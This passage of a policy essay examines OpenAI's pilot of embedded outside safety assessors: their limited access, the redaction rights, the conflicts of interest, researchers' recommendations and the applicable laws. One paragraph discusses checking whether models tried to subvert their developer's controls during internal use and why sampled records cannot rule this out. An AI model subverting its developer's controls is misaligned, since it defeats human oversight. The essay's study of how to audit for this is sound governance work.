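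A reader who learns that OpenAI removed some evidence still can't tell how damaging that evidence was. Suppose Transluce concluded that one of OpenAI's tests misses most cases of deception, and OpenAI removed the figures and examples. The public would have only Transluce's word for the conclusion. That is still better than OpenAI's word if readers have reason to trust Transluce, but other researchers couldn't check it. The same problem arises with other companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose.

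Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found something alarming in a model that OpenAI planned to release, it could tell the committee, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act. OpenAI has reasons to keep such results secret, since competitors could learn from them what an unreleased model can do. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't use Transluce's findings to object to a model before its release.

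### The argument over "employee-like access"

Critics objected to the programme as soon as OpenAI announced it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

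Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, was harsher, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. He may have a grievance, but he knew better than most what outside investigators need from the company.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors were getting "deep access" to particularly sensitive models and tools that the company's own researchers rely on. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. She added that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

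The critics are right that the pilots fell short of Altman's commitment. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, though it had every reason to describe the arrangement kindly. Mowshowitz agreed with the critics, although he thought OpenAI had picked four good organisations and was glad they were there at all. He noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's commitment and presented the pilots as fulfilling a different one, made under what it called the White House Accord. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds, since the AI Evaluator Forum had already set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments, although nobody could make a company follow them.

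Apollo soon questioned whether its access was too narrow for the work. The announced scope covered training, evaluations and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whose reading is correct without seeing the contract.

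If Meinke is right, Apollo could still find a fault at OpenAI but could hardly establish that there were none. One of the claims it set out to assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. A single counterexample would refute this claim, but Apollo would need to see everything the models did to confirm it. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records, could recognise subversion reliably, and found none. It could be about 95% confident that subversion occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the records it had drawn from, but it would know nothing about the records OpenAI had left out. Researchers at Nightingale similarly said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result.

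Apollo's complaint counts in favour of the arrangement in one respect, because it became public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. The missing approval for Microsoft's test in India took about a year and a half to become public. An assessor that depended on OpenAI for its profits would have had more reason to keep quiet.

### Money, selection and conflicts of interest

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This is stricter than the rules for company auditors, who may take a fee from the company they judge. The arrangement removes the simplest motive for leniency, but Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI could punish a harsh report by not inviting it back. An organisation that studies advanced models can't do much of its work if developers stop inviting it.

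OpenAI also chose all four assessors, and it knew some of them well. Apollo had already worked with it on several studies of deceptive behaviour, and METR had investigated it twice that year. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat. OpenAI may have had few qualified alternatives, though, and Apollo's public complaint suggests that familiarity hasn't made it timid. Assigning and paying assessors centrally, as in the Gujarat trial, would take the choice away from OpenAI if there were enough qualified candidates.

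Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as independent. According to Mowshowitz's account of a report in The Information, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that its managers care about something other than the money. But OpenAI could still try to buy Goodfire, which gives the company an obvious reason not to offend it. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, the work may well make training safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

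OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Audit law applies cooling-off periods to auditors who leave to work for a client, but AI developers have mostly worried about assessors leaving for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods as a way to protect a developer's intellectual property, and Reuters reported talks about stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Either kind of rule could be reasonable, but barring assessors from joining a competitor such as Anthropic would not stop them from hoping for a job at OpenAI.

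OpenAI also has the right to approve Transluce's staff and screen them for conflicts of interest. It would have good reason to reject someone who owned shares in a rival, but much less reason to reject someone who hoped to profit from OpenAI's success, which is the conflict the public should worry about. An outside body could check for both kinds of conflict.

An assessor that owns no OpenAI shares and takes no fee from the company may still earn a large part of its income from Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that would lose money if a major release were late. Transluce's published terms for this pilot cover payment from OpenAI but not from its shareholders, although Transluce also has a separate independence policy. American audit law goes further by covering any mutual interest between the auditor and the client. An equivalent rule for AI would cover each large shareholder and cloud supplier,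 and might disqualify many people, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google between them have invested in both of the leading American developers.

### What researchers have asked for

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September, after Altman's promise. The table compares these recommendations with the terms that Apollo, Transluce and OpenAI have disclosed.

| | Recommendation | Disclosed terms at OpenAI |
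|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as for employees who do similar work, with a specific reason for every refusal | OpenAI decides on each request |
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | One from Transluce, two from Apollo |
| Redactions | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | A right to request removal of any non-public information, in Transluce's case |
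| Serious concerns | A named senior employee must respond; unresolved ones go to the board or a similar body, and in future to government | Executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |
| Follow-up | The developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how | No such duty in the terms Transluce published |

The disclosed terms match the recommendations most closely on escalation and least closely on access and length. Continuous assessment matters because a developer changes its models and safeguards all the time, so a report can be out of date within months. It would also make it harder for a company to behave well only while assessors are present. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks, which include demands on staff time on both sides, a greater risk of leaks, and legal trouble for a developer if assessors happen to find something improper.

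*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit should give. They range from reviews of limited length to continuous checks that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The first pilots are near the bottom of this scale because they are short and OpenAI decides what assessors see.

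*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposed that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety rules. This is a more modest task than judging a model, and it would be particularly useful for the failures that involved the joint board. Without needing an opinion on how dangerous GPT-4 was, a compliance reviewer could have listed every deployment, asked for each approval, and found that the approval for India was missing. Helen Toner did roughly this when she asked for the paperwork on GPT-4's features. None of the four assessors at OpenAI has this as its main task.

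The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its own conditions in its final report. If several assessors do this in the same form, readers will be able to compare how OpenAI and Anthropic treat their assessors. But a standard can only make bad terms visible. An assessor that finds its terms below the minimum can publish that fact or withdraw, and if it withdraws, the developer may find another assessor that will accept them.

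### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on tests of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the most capable models, though the code doesn't give those evaluators a say in the release. It allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed.

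On outside assessment, California's SB 53 requires only that large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new model. A company that barely used outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois has copied the first duty in SB 315 and added a stronger one, that large developers "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. These audits resemble the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed. But a developer that retains its own auditor presumably also chooses and pays it, so Illinois may reproduce the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to invent their readings.

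In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not need an invitation from OpenAI, and the company could not decline to have them back. Charnock and colleagues note that onsite inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would also create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The draft has one Republican backer and is far from becoming law.

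Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". Developers would still run their own tests and qualified third parties would add theirs, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increases. Governments would build on the industry's existing standards and involve its experts from the start, but keep authority over the important decisions.

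The proposal is notable because Microsoft once shared the power to approve OpenAI's releases with OpenAI alone. It is consistent with Microsoft's support for licensing in 2023, and it would subject Microsoft's own investments to a reviewer the company doesn't control. Microsoft also has commercial reasons to support it. A rule that applies only to what Microsoft calls "frontier-defining" models could restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than Microsoft, if Microsoft's own models are less advanced. Some of the industry experts whom governments would consult on the standards would also come from Microsoft. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one. Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the resulting rules served the public, and a test that a government can enforce would improve on the current American system, where a developer can end its outside assessments whenever the contracts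 allow.

### Whether outsiders know enough

A defender of partner review could accept most of the criticism of Microsoft and still doubt that outside assessors like Apollo can replace it. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Microsoft has hundreds of staff who work on responsible AI, knows how its customers use the models, and can pay for as much testing as it likes.

The evidence so far suggests that outside assessors know more about the dangers they specialise in. In three weeks, one person from METR found weaknesses at Anthropic that nobody had noticed. But outside assessors know much less about products, and may not know how a hospital or a bank has connected a model to its other software. A partner that sells to both could tell them. Microsoft could give OpenAI's assessors this information in an open session, as the sponsor of a drug trial does, without taking part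 in their verdict.

Outside assessors' lack of access is a weakness, but it comes from the contracts. Assessors aren't inherently less able than a partner to read a company's records. Microsoft obtained its access in return for billions of dollars, which a non-profit group can't offer, so such a group can get comparable rights only through OpenAI's goodwill or a law. OpenAI's goodwill has led to four pilots and a public dispute about their scope within a month.

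Funding may be the hardest problem to solve. An assessor that refuses fees from developers has to rely on donations or government grants, which may not pay for enough specialists to monitor several companies continuously. If it accepts fees, it takes on some of the same conflicts of interest as an auditor or a rating agency. A separate body could fund the work from a levy on all large developers, so that no single company could reward a lenient assessor. Government staff could also do the work, but politicians can choose reviewers for the answer they expect, as the FDA's peptide panel showed. No AI developer has yet had to accept either arrangement.
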